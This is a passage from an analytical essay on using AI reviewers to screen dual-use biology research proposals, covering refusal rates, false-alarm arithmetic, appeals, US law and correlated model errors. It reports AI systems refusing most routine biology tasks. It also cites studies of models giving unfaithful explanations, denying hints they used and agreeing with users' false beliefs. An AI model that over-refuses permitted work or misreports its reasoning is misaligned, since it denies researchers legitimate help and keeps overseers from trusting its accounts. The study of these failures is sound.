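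Safeguards can also change without any change in the model's name. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. A university that tested an AI reviewer built on one of the other three models in May would have been using a substantially different system by July, perhaps without knowing it.

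### When an AI reviewer refuses to review

A dual-use proposal contains many of the words that safeguards screen for, so a filter may block a request to assess it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens often. Fourteen experts wrote 107 biology tasks. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 were fictional requests with a hidden hazard, usually in an attached data file. In one version of the test, models were asked to do the tasks. In the other, they reviewed the tasks, deciding whether to accept or refuse each one on biosecurity grounds and naming the type of risk.

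When GPT-5.5 acted as a reviewer, 60% of the routine tasks were refused. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 20%, or a third of those it received. The filter was the bigger obstacle, but removing it wouldn't have made GPT-5.5 a good reviewer of routine work.

The models also missed most of the hidden hazards. When asked to review the dangerous tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of them, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. Wintermute and colleagues think this suggests that letting models reason about a task helps, but they call the estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs. The hazards were also unusually well hidden. An honest applicant describes the organism and the aim of the experiment openly, so a model should do better on most real proposals. The low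 scores are more worrying when an applicant wants to deceive the reviewer or hasn't noticed the danger.

When the models had to do the work themselves, they usually refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones (correlation 0.91). This suggests that the safeguards reacted mainly to wording, since published research on pathogens uses alarming terms and the experts had written the dangerous tasks to avoid them. Not all the routine tasks were entirely safe, so some of those refusals may be defensible. Most of the lead researchers also work for biotech firms that would benefit from fewer refusals.

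Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests. Newer models may find more of the hidden hazards, but that wouldn't help a committee much if a filter still stopped them from reading the file. A university would also have to decide how its software records a blocked review. Recording it as a flag would fill the committee's agenda with harmless pathogen research, while recording nothing could let a proposal pass without anyone having assessed it. The safest rule is to send every blocked proposal to a person and count the blocks separately from the model's judgments.

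Vetted access could remove most of the blocks. Marshall and colleagues propose that companies keep the most dangerous information from nearly everyone but let verified researchers ask about other dual-use work. Anthropic already does something similar. In November 2026 it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. A university that wanted an AI reviewer would probably need vetted access.

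Deciding who gets that access is another dual-use judgment, and the company may rely on a university's biosafety committee to help make it. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that AI companies verify researchers' identities, rely partly on universities' vetting, including biosafety review, and then monitor how people use the models. That makes sense while people do the biosafety review. If the committee came to depend on the same company's model, the company would be relying on a judgment that its own product had helped make.

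A university could also avoid the company's filter by running a downloadable model on its own computers. In the BioTIER test, no downloadable model refused even half of the dangerous questions. Refusing so few is a serious weakness in a public chatbot, but it could be useful in a reviewer that has to discuss an experiment's dangers. Downloadable models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, and the university would have to do its own testing.

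### What 95% accuracy would mean

Even a much better AI reviewer would raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous proposals are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 proposals need escalation, meaning a full review by a committee. Suppose also that the AI reviewer has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of the proposals that need escalation, and a specificity of 95%, so it passes 95% of those that don't. It would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 499 of the other 9,980. Only 19 of its 518 flags, or just under 4%, would be correct.

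The refusal rates from RefusalBench give a rough idea of how the tested models would compare. Refusing to help with a task isn't the same as reviewing a proposal, so the figures are only illustrative:

| Reviewer | Caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 19 | 499 | 3.7% |
| Grok 4.20's refusal rates | 16 | 299 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's refusal rates | 20 | 3,323 | 0.6% |
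| Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rates | 20 | 7,645 | 0.3% |

Whether 499 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a proposal is flagged. If someone at the university takes a closer look, people read 518 proposals instead of 10,000, and each university gets only a few. If flagged proposals go straight to the ITPRB, the panel would have to complete 518 full assessments, each with a 90-day target. If a flag suspends funding, as NIH's broad screening did in 2025, 499 harmless projects are stopped along with the 19 that need attention.

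Better specificity would reduce the workload most. At 99.9% specificity, the reviewer would raise only about 10 false alarms, and two-thirds of its flags would be right. Perfect sensitivity would catch just one more dangerous proposal, though that one could matter more than all the false alarms together. A second AI reviewer with the same accuracy could check the flags. If the two systems made unrelated mistakes, this would cut the false alarms from 499 to about 25 but miss one more dangerous proposal.

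The figure of 20 is invented, and the true number depends on how universities read the 2026 definitions. If 200 of the 10,000 proposals needed escalation, 28% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. A university could get a similar improvement by running the AI only on proposals that involve pathogens or toxins. If there were 500 of these, including all 20 dangerous ones, the reviewer would catch 19 and raise 24 false alarms, so 44% of its flags would be correct. But if the university picked out the 500 with a keyword list like the one in the preprint study, the list could miss the tuberculosis proposal, and the AI would never review it.

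## Reasons, secrecy and appeal

A false alarm can cost a laboratory months of funding, and the applicant can correct it only by finding out what caused it. Critics of both committees and AI complain of opacity, a word that covers several problems. The process may be secret, so that outsiders don't know who reviews a proposal or by what criteria. Decisions may go unpublished. Reviewers may announce a decision without giving their reasons. Even when they give reasons, it may be impossible to inspect the brain or neural network that produced the decision and check that those reasons were the real ones.

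An agency could change its rules to make its review process public, publish its decisions and give reasons for them. But rules can't make it possible to see how a reviewer reached a decision, because nobody can directly observe a virologist's thinking, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of a large language model.

### What the health department doesn't publish

The health department already has much of the information that the public lacks. GAO found that in December 2024 the department's agencies sent the President's homeland security adviser a report on their dual-use projects, including the outcomes of risk reviews and the measures taken to reduce risks. The department published nothing comparable. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said that no rule requires them to publish such information. Officials at ASPR and the CDC supported publishing general information,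 such as how many proposals the agencies had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of the risk.

In January 2026 GAO recommended that the department publish review outcomes, safety measures and project totals, as far as security allows. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open once a new policy was in place. It had still not acted on GAO's 2023 advice to disclose the P3CO reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria.

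P3CO's criteria were public, but the identities of the people applying them were not. ASPR names the three projects that NIH funded at least in part and directs readers to their grant records. For the proposal that got no money, it withholds the details "because the work was not funded". Funders usually keep unsuccessful applications confidential for reasons unrelated to danger, such as protecting applicants' ideas from rivals. As a result, anyone can look up the risky research that the government accepted, but future applicants learn almost nothing from the clearest refusal.

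The U.S. Government's 2026 policy should improve on this. The ITPRB must name its members, although the policy doesn't specify to whom. Its annual public report doesn't have to explain its recommendations. The policy doesn't require anyone to report publicly what the funding agencies then decided or what local IREs concluded. Agencies will send the White House separate annual reports on the reviewed research but don't have to publish them. The government could therefore still disclose much less about its reviews than it knows.

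### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified, because a refusal can be dangerous information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing people's attention to a potent idea, even if the facts are already public. Someone looking for a way to cause harm might find hundreds of possibilities in the scientific literature and not know which would work. If a panel with access to intelligence publicly blocks research on one of them as too dangerous, it helps that person choose.

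Published results raise the same worry more directly. One example GAO found in the literature is a 2001 mousepox study, which raised fears that terrorists could use its techniques to make smallpox more dangerous.

The tuberculosis study shows the limits of this argument. Specialists already know that tuberculosis can become resistant to drugs, so a notice that the panel had refused a study because of resistance would help nobody. The useful test is whether a reason adds to what a capable reader already knows. Naming one of the policy's seven outcomes usually adds nothing, but a technical account of why the panel expected the experiment to succeed might.

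Disclosing reasons to the applicant also carries different risks from disclosing them to the public. The applicant wrote the proposal and probably understands it better than the panel does, so detailed reasons reveal little to them unless those reasons rest on classified intelligence or go beyond what the applicant had thought of. An agency can withhold a refusal from the public and still explain it fully to the applicant.

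Statistics are safer to publish than cases, and the government already publishes some. The program that regulates the most dangerous agents and toxins reports each year how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied. But statistics provide little secrecy when the totals are small. P3CO handled so few projects that a table showing one refusal in 2024 would describe a single laboratory's proposal. The ITPRB could combine several years' figures or delay publication, but this would tell applicants less about how it currently applies the rules.

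### Whether an AI's explanation is the real one

An AI reviewer can write a page of reasons for every decision, which few committees have time to do. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. An explanation can be well argued and scientifically correct without being faithful.

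The usual way to test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using it. In dual-use review, the hint might be a famous university's name or an official's covering note. A model influenced by either could write an explanation that discussed only the biology.

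Models can also contradict themselves without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and then the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued plausibly each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% when it reasoned first. An agency could run a similar check by asking whether the tuberculosis study is potential DGOF research and, separately, whether it falls outside the definition.

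All these models are old, and the tests used short questions with simple answers. Newer models that reason at length may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one exam. Faithfulness also depends on the difficulty of the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but is often "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer and keeps writing. A model's account of how it estimated a chain of risks may therefore deserve more trust than its account of why it flagged a proposal that looked alarming from the first line.

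The final explanation may also omit things that appear in the model's written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in downloadable models. An agency should therefore keep the full written reasoning as well as the letter it sends the applicant. Even that reasoning can be incomplete. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that corrected an error internally without changing the written steps, and models that had the right knowledge but agreed with a user's false belief and then justified it. This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT gave DOGE the answers it wanted, as Judge McMahon suspected.

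People's stated reasons can also differ from what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. The order of multiple-choice options can sway language models in much the same way. A biosafety committee's minutes record what members said, but members may not know what influenced their decisions.

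### Rerunning the tuberculosis decision

The advantage of an AI reviewer is that its explanations can be tested. Suppose it flags the tuberculosis study as potential DGOF research and gives drug resistance as the decisive reason. An official could run the same proposal 100 times, then change one detail and run it 100 times more. The results, invented here, might be:

| Version of the proposal | Flags in 100 runs |
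|---|---|
| As submitted | 92 |
| Different university | 91 |
| Resistance no longer a goal | 89 |
| Paragraph on past epidemics removed | 12 |

The university's name made no clear difference, which is reassuring. Removing the reason given as decisive changed almost nothing, while removing a paragraph of historical background nearly eliminated the flags. The explanation was scientifically reasonable but probably wrong about what caused the flags. The applicant would have good grounds for a fresh review, though the study might still deserve its flag.

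*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a general form of this test. The tester changes the factors that were decisive according to the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. Developers can also use such tests in training to produce models whose explanations better predict their decisions.

A failed test doesn't always show that an explanation was false. The AI might flag any study that could produce resistance or increase transmission, and the proposed study might do both. Removing resistance alone would then leave the flag in place, even though resistance was a sufficient reason for it. The official would have to remove each feature separately and then both together. Edits can also make a proposal incoherent, such as when resistance is removed from the aims but remains in the title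 and budget.

A committee can't rerun a decision this way, but an official can question its members. This is sometimes more useful, because members can explain a technical point or admit a mistake. However, their answers are further explanations, and the official can't check them against a rerun.

To rerun a review, an agency needs a log of the exact proposal, the instructions, the model's version and settings, any documents the model looked up and every output. The log should also show who accepted or overruled the result. Even with a perfect log, the agency can't rerun the review if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so it would need a contract that keeps old versions available, or a downloadable model that it can store itself.

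Access to the system has to be limited too. Someone who could submit unlimited proposals could rank hundreds of ideas by danger, which is the information secrecy is meant to protect. An appeals official should therefore run the tests and give the applicant the results, with the sensitive parts removed. The applicant could suggest which details to change.

### Reasons, a reply and an appeal

Reviewers who refuse a study should give the applicant reasons specific enough to act on. The statement that the tuberculosis study "raises DGOF concerns" is too vague to help. If reviewers explain that they see a non-trivial chance of resistance and think a resistant strain could spread for years before doctors controlled it, the microbiologist can challenge the prediction or redesign the study.

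The applicant should also be able to reply before the decision is final, since reviewers may have misunderstood the experiment. Under the 2026 policy, the investigator helps write the risk-benefit assessment, and the ITPRB may ask for more information. But the policy includes no step for the investigator to see and answer a draft recommendation.

The policy also provides no appeal. NIH makes the final decision, so a senior official could in principle depart from the panel's advice, but applicants have no set procedure or deadline for requesting this. Local decisions can be just as final. NIH officials told GAO that the agency would not fund a proposal without approval from the university's IBC or IRE. Five colleagues, or an AI system they rely on, could therefore end a project before any federal reviewer assessed its risks.

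An AI reviewer could consider an applicant's reply and reassess the proposal within minutes. But models that defer to a user's false belief might also give in to a confident applicant who is wrong. Appeals should go to a person who took no part in the first decision and has the authority to reverse it.

Secret evidence makes a fair appeal harder. In some British immigration cases involving national security, a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret material and argues on the person's behalf, but generally can't discuss the material with them afterwards. A scientist with clearance could do the same for the microbiologist. The restriction would do more harm in science than in law, since the applicant may be the only person who can spot the technical mistake.

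Appeals also bias review towards leniency, because rejected applicants can appeal but nobody appeals on behalf of the people an approved study might endanger. If reviewers make ten false alarms and ten misses, and appeals correct half the false alarms, five false alarms and ten misses remain. Independent checks of approvals would help correct this. The 2026 policy provides a limited version by allowing the ITPRB to audit up to 25% of the attestations that research raises no concerns.

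### What American law requires

American law gives rejected applicants a weak right to reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant. It must also briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. This probably covers a refused grant, but a sentence or two may be enough. The Act binds federal agencies, not university committees.

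Courts can also overturn decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and they judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. They rarely investigate what officials were thinking. A decision could therefore survive a legal challenge even if the official adopted a sensible explanation from an AI that didn't reflect how the AI reached its conclusion. The exception is pretext, as in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. Logs and reruns of an AI's review could provide similar evidence.

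Applicants face other obstacles in court. Judges give agencies wide discretion over how to divide money that Congress has provided for a general purpose. The constitutional right to a hearing generally protects only benefits that someone already has a claim to, and a scientist has no such claim to a grant that NIH hasn't awarded. NIH's own appeal process for peer review, set out in 2011, covers problems such as bias, conflicts of interest and factual errors. An appeal can lead to a new scientific review, but the process wasn't designed for disputes about dual-use risk.

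Scientists who already hold grants are in a stronger but still insecure position. In June 2025 a federal judge called the directives behind NIH's cancellation of hundreds of grants "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered NIH to restore some of the funding, as Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. That August the Supreme Court partly suspended the ruling, reasoning that claims over the cancelled grants probably belonged in the court that handles contract disputes with the government. The humanities grants case was decided on other grounds, so it didn't establish a general right to an explanation from an AI.

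The main federal rules on government AI, as written, go further. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as health, safety or access to critical government resources. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. They must also, "when appropriate", offer affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

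The memo doesn't mention research grants, but it presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions about the safety, development or use of hazardous biological agents. If NIH refused the tuberculosis study mainly because of an AI's assessment, the rules would probably apply, even if a person signed the decision. They would be less likely to apply if the AI only sent the proposal to a panel that made its own assessment. An AI could also qualify if it cleared a proposal that nobody then read, because its output would be the main reason no one looked further.

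Even where the rules apply, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small pilot programs are exempt. The agency must publish summaries of its waivers and an annual inventory of its AI uses, so the public should at least know if NIH uses an AI reviewer. But the memo excludes AI in national security systems, which might include a classified tool for the ITPRB. It also doesn't govern AI that a university buys for its own IRE. The appeal provision refers to individuals, but the formal applicant for an NIH grant is usually the university. Most importantly, OMB specifies that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant couldn't sue to enforce it.

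A later memo on buying language models, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to let their own users report outputs that break its principles. That provision does not give an equivalent channel to a scientist affected by such an output.

Appeal rights for existing grants may soon shrink. In May 2026 OMB and 41 other agencies and departments proposed new rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that agencies would not have to allow objections, hearings or appeals when they end a grant for any reason other than the recipient breaking its terms. Agencies could also order work to stop for up to 90 days. Vergano (2026) wrote in *White House proposes new rules giving political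 appointees final say* that political appointees would have the final say on research grants and that the review process would become opaque.

Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule until December 11, 2026. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule, is campaigning for an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*). Congress had not decided by mid-November, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026). If the block lapses and OMB adopts the rule unchanged, NIH could end a tuberculosis grant because the agency's priorities had changed, without having to hear the laboratory's objections.

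## Shared errors and single points of failure

When one university's biosafety committee misjudges a dual-use proposal, another university's committee may still judge a similar one correctly. If both universities used the same AI reviewer, it would probably misjudge both proposals. A single model that replaced many committees could therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still let through every proposal of one dangerous kind.

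### Ten institutions and one model

Suppose ten institutions each receive a proposal for the same kind of dangerous research. If each institution's committee reviews its proposal independently and has a 20% chance of missing the danger, the chance that all ten catch it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At least one proposal therefore gets through about 89% of the time, but all ten get through only about once in 10 million times. If the institutions instead share one AI reviewer that has a 5% chance of missing that kind of research and gives every institution the same verdict, there is a 95% chance that no proposal gets through and a 5% chance that all ten do.

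| Reviewers | None gets through | At least one | All ten | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent committees, each missing 20% | 11% | 89% | 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| One shared model, missing 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 2 |
| One shared model, missing 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Ten unrelated models, each missing 5% | 60% | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |

If a single lapse is enough to cause a disaster, the committees' pattern is far worse, because they almost always produce at least one. Even an equally inaccurate shared model would be safer, since its mistakes would all happen on the same occasions. But most dangerous projects don't end in disaster. If each project that got through had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an outbreak, the committees' average of two projects would cause one about 0.2% of the time, and the equally inaccurate model would do the same. When the risk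 per project is that small, the chance of an outbreak depends almost entirely on the average number of lapses, not on whether they happen together.

Mistakes are harder to notice when institutions share a model. When independent committees err, they nearly always disagree with one another, and if one university stops a study, the researcher may well point out that another approved it. Institutions that share a model lose this disagreement, and ten identical approvals could look like strong evidence that the work is safe.

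A fixed model that misses this kind of research one year will also miss it the next. The 5% is the chance that the model has this blind spot at all. If ten such proposals arrived every year for five years, the committees would let through about ten in total. The model would most likely let through none, but there would be a 5% chance that it let through all 50. Dual-use research also involves many kinds of danger. If the model had a separate 5% chance of missing each of 20 kinds, there would be a 64% chance that it missed at least one kind completely. Applicants may also learn to write proposals that the model will approve.

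A blind spot in a shared model is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one change fixes it everywhere, while each committee would have to correct its own. By then, however, ten laboratories may have begun research whose risks the model missed.

Real committees aren't fully independent either, because their members have similar training and read the same policy. Whole panels can overlook a question, as NIH's advisers did in 2006 when they recommended bird flu research without much thought of misuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no committee would think of the danger, and that otherwise each committee misses it 11% of the time. Each committee still misses about 20% overall. But at least one of the ten proposals now gets through 72% of the time, and all ten get through about 10% of the time, twice as often as with the more accurate shared model.

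### Lessons from hiring

If universities chose their own AI reviewers, they would probably all pick the one that seemed most accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that such choices can leave everyone worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second candidate on the same list. A separate evaluation, even a less accurate one, might have ranked a better candidate first.

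Under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms does better by adopting it whatever the other does, even though the two together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. This can happen without any breakdown or sudden change in the world. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a later paper (2026) on a related hiring market, gives an upper bound on the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

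Neither result transfers directly to dual-use review. Firms compete for candidates, but one university's approval of a study doesn't use up anything another university needs. In the ten-institution example, the more accurate shared model does let fewer dangerous proposals through. An independent second look is still valuable, though, and universities still have no incentive to provide one. A university that chose a slightly less accurate model for the sake of variety would make its own reviews less accurate, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else.

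False alarms raise a question of fairness. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer or lender who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason doesn't usually wrong that person. The moral problem arises when many employers or lenders apply the same rule and shut the same person out everywhere. A sensible rule can also do this, but an arbitrary rule has nothing to justify the harm. Breaking up a monopoly may not help, because different algorithms trained on the same data can reject the same people.

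If a quirk in a shared model led it to reject a microbiologist's harmless tuberculosis study, moving to another university would bring the same verdict. But the policy is meant to block studies that really are dangerous everywhere, and a system is seriously flawed if researchers can move until they find a lenient committee. The objection to shared models therefore applies to false alarms and hardly at all to correct refusals.

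Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models of similar quality and choosing one at random for each decision. In hiring, this spreads the errors among applicants with little or no loss to employers. In dual-use review, it could be dangerous. If ten institutions used ten unrelated models that each missed 5% of dangerous proposals, the average number of misses would be the same as with one shared model, but the chance that at least one institution would miss a given dangerous proposal would rise from 5% to 40%. An appeal to a person who doesn't rely on the model would let the microbiologist challenge a refusal without giving dangerous proposals extra chances to pass.

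### How often models err together

Models from different developers can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if the models had different developers and designs.

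The same researchers found support for Creel and Hellman's worry in a simulated job market. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable.

Agreement on a wrong answer is an imperfect guide to dual-use screening, where the answer is often just "flag" or "pass" and any two models that miss a proposal automatically agree. What matters there is whether they miss the same proposals. Researchers measure this with the correlation between errors, which they often convert into an effective number of independent judges:

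effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are equivalent to ten independent judges if r is 0, and to a single judge if r is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two studies found even stronger correlations in forecasting, which is closer than these tasks to predicting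 what an experiment might produce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found them among three different models, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found them among copies of the same model.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Three different models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
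| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Six leading models and five small downloadable ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

People seem to be more independent than the models. Kohli estimates that a group of human judges would have an effective number of about four to six on the same questions. But the "right" answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people, so a defensible reading that the models shared but most people rejected would count as a shared error.

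Evidence from scientific review is more relevant and more mixed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer, built on GPT-5.2, outscored the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the criticisms of any two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. Some of that overlap may be harmless or even useful, because two reviewers should both notice a serious flaw. The AI reviewers were also limited to five criticisms per paper, which probably pushed them towards the most obvious ones.

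*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found more variety among AI systems that looked for errors researchers had planted in astrophysics papers. Systems with similar overall success rates caught visibly different errors, and two hardly agreed on which mistakes in numbers and citations they caught. This suggests that the software and instructions around a model, as well as the choice of model, can make reviews more independent.

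How correlated models' errors appear depends heavily on which models are compared. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compared only OpenAI's models, their errors didn't seem correlated, and a correlation appeared only as it added more varied models. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for dual-use proposals, so a university can't yet know how much independence a second model would add.

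### Updates, outages and withdrawals

A shared model's standards can change overnight for every university that uses it, whereas a committee's standards usually change slowly as members come and go. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three downloadable models score the same machine-learning research proposals. If a funder had selected the top 30% by score, switching to the new version would have replaced 37% to 59% of the selected proposals. That was 12 to 35 percentage points more than the change from running the same version twice.

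New model versions weren't reliably stricter or more lenient. One model became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The new version of a third model, Mistral Small, gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific critique of each one. An official who read only the critiques might not have noticed that the scores had become useless. A general test of the model might not have revealed the problem either, because the same version still worked normally on computer code.

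Adjusting the threshold can correct for a model that has become uniformly harsher, but not for one that now ranks the proposals' danger in a different order, because two proposals with the same old score may have very different new ones. In that case, Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old version.

Suppliers can change a model without announcing it. A 2026 audit of AI evaluators, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June and got opposite results. Its inference, from this single case, is that the supplier had silently updated the model. Even a fixed model can behave differently if the supplier changes the systems that run it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a change in the behavior of a Claude model that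 Anthropic describes as a fixed version. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so an overall average could have hidden the change.

An outage is a simpler problem. If a shared model goes offline, screening stops at every university that relies on it, whereas a committee that can't meet holds up only its own university's proposals. With 10,000 proposals a year, about 40 would arrive each working day, and more before a grant deadline. A delay of a few days would do little harm to reviews that take weeks. The greater danger is that software might treat a missing verdict as a pass. Universities should decide in advance that proposals without a verdict will wait or go to a person.

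Permanent withdrawal of a model is worse, because a university may have let its own expertise decline. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study of essay marking, after the supplier classed it as a legacy model, which left a gap in the data. A national reviewer in the same position could have to replace its model in a hurry, with little time to find out which verdicts the replacement would change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that the supplier alone decides such changes, including whether an existing name starts to refer to a different model.

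A downloadable model, kept on each university's own computers, would avoid most of these problems. It would stay the same until the university changed it, and one university's outage wouldn't affect the others. But all the copies would still tend to miss the same risks in a proposal.

### Sensitive proposals in one place

A central AI reviewer would also gather sensitive documents in one place. Suppose ten universities each keep their own files and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach that year is about 18%, but it would probably expose only a tenth of the files. A central system with the same 2% chance would be breached less often, but a breach would expose every file. The expected number of stolen files is the same in both cases.

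The central breach is probably still worse. A thief with every proposal could compare them and pick out the most useful, and the AI's danger scores would make this much easier. The collection would also attract more capable attackers, so the 2% might be too low. On the other hand, a national system could afford better security than a small university.

Keeping less data would reduce the loss. The system could delete the text of harmless proposals after review and leave the full records of flagged ones with the universities that submitted them. But rerunning disputed decisions requires exact records. A reasonable compromise would be to keep those records, encrypted, at the university until the appeal period ends.

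### The single human panel

Human review can be centralised too. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy relies on a single panel, the ITPRB. If its members misunderstand a kind of experiment, they could give the same wrong advice about every proposal of that kind. A change of members could shift the panel's verdicts much as a software update would shift an AI reviewer's. Dozens of projects paused in 2025 are still waiting for the panel to start work, a delay similar to one caused by an AI outage.

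It will also hold sensitive documents, including the full risk assessments, the mitigation plans, and the investigators' attestations on potential DGOF proposals that agencies are considering. The White House budget office (OMB) also receives the attestations.

The panel's members can disagree, which gives officials some warning that a case is hard, whereas a single central AI reviewer may return a confident verdict even on a hard case. The panel also sees mainly proposals that a university or agency has already identified as worrying. An AI reviewer that screened every proposal would work at an earlier stage, and the proposals it passed might get no further review. A dangerous proposal that it missed would then never reach the panel.

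### Second models, test sets and local review

Using different developers' models helps most when two models read the same proposal and either can send it to a committee. If each misses 5% and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 0.25%. With correlated errors, the calculation is:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each model's miss rate. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among the leading models, both would miss 2.9%. That is still a useful improvement on the 5% that one model would miss alone, but chance would account for less than a tenth of the shared misses.

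A much weaker model could help as much if it made different mistakes. The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable ones. Pairing a leading model that misses 5% of harmful proposals with a small one that misses 35% would leave about 2.5% missed by both. But if the small model also flagged 35% of harmless proposals, the committee would have thousands of extra files to read.

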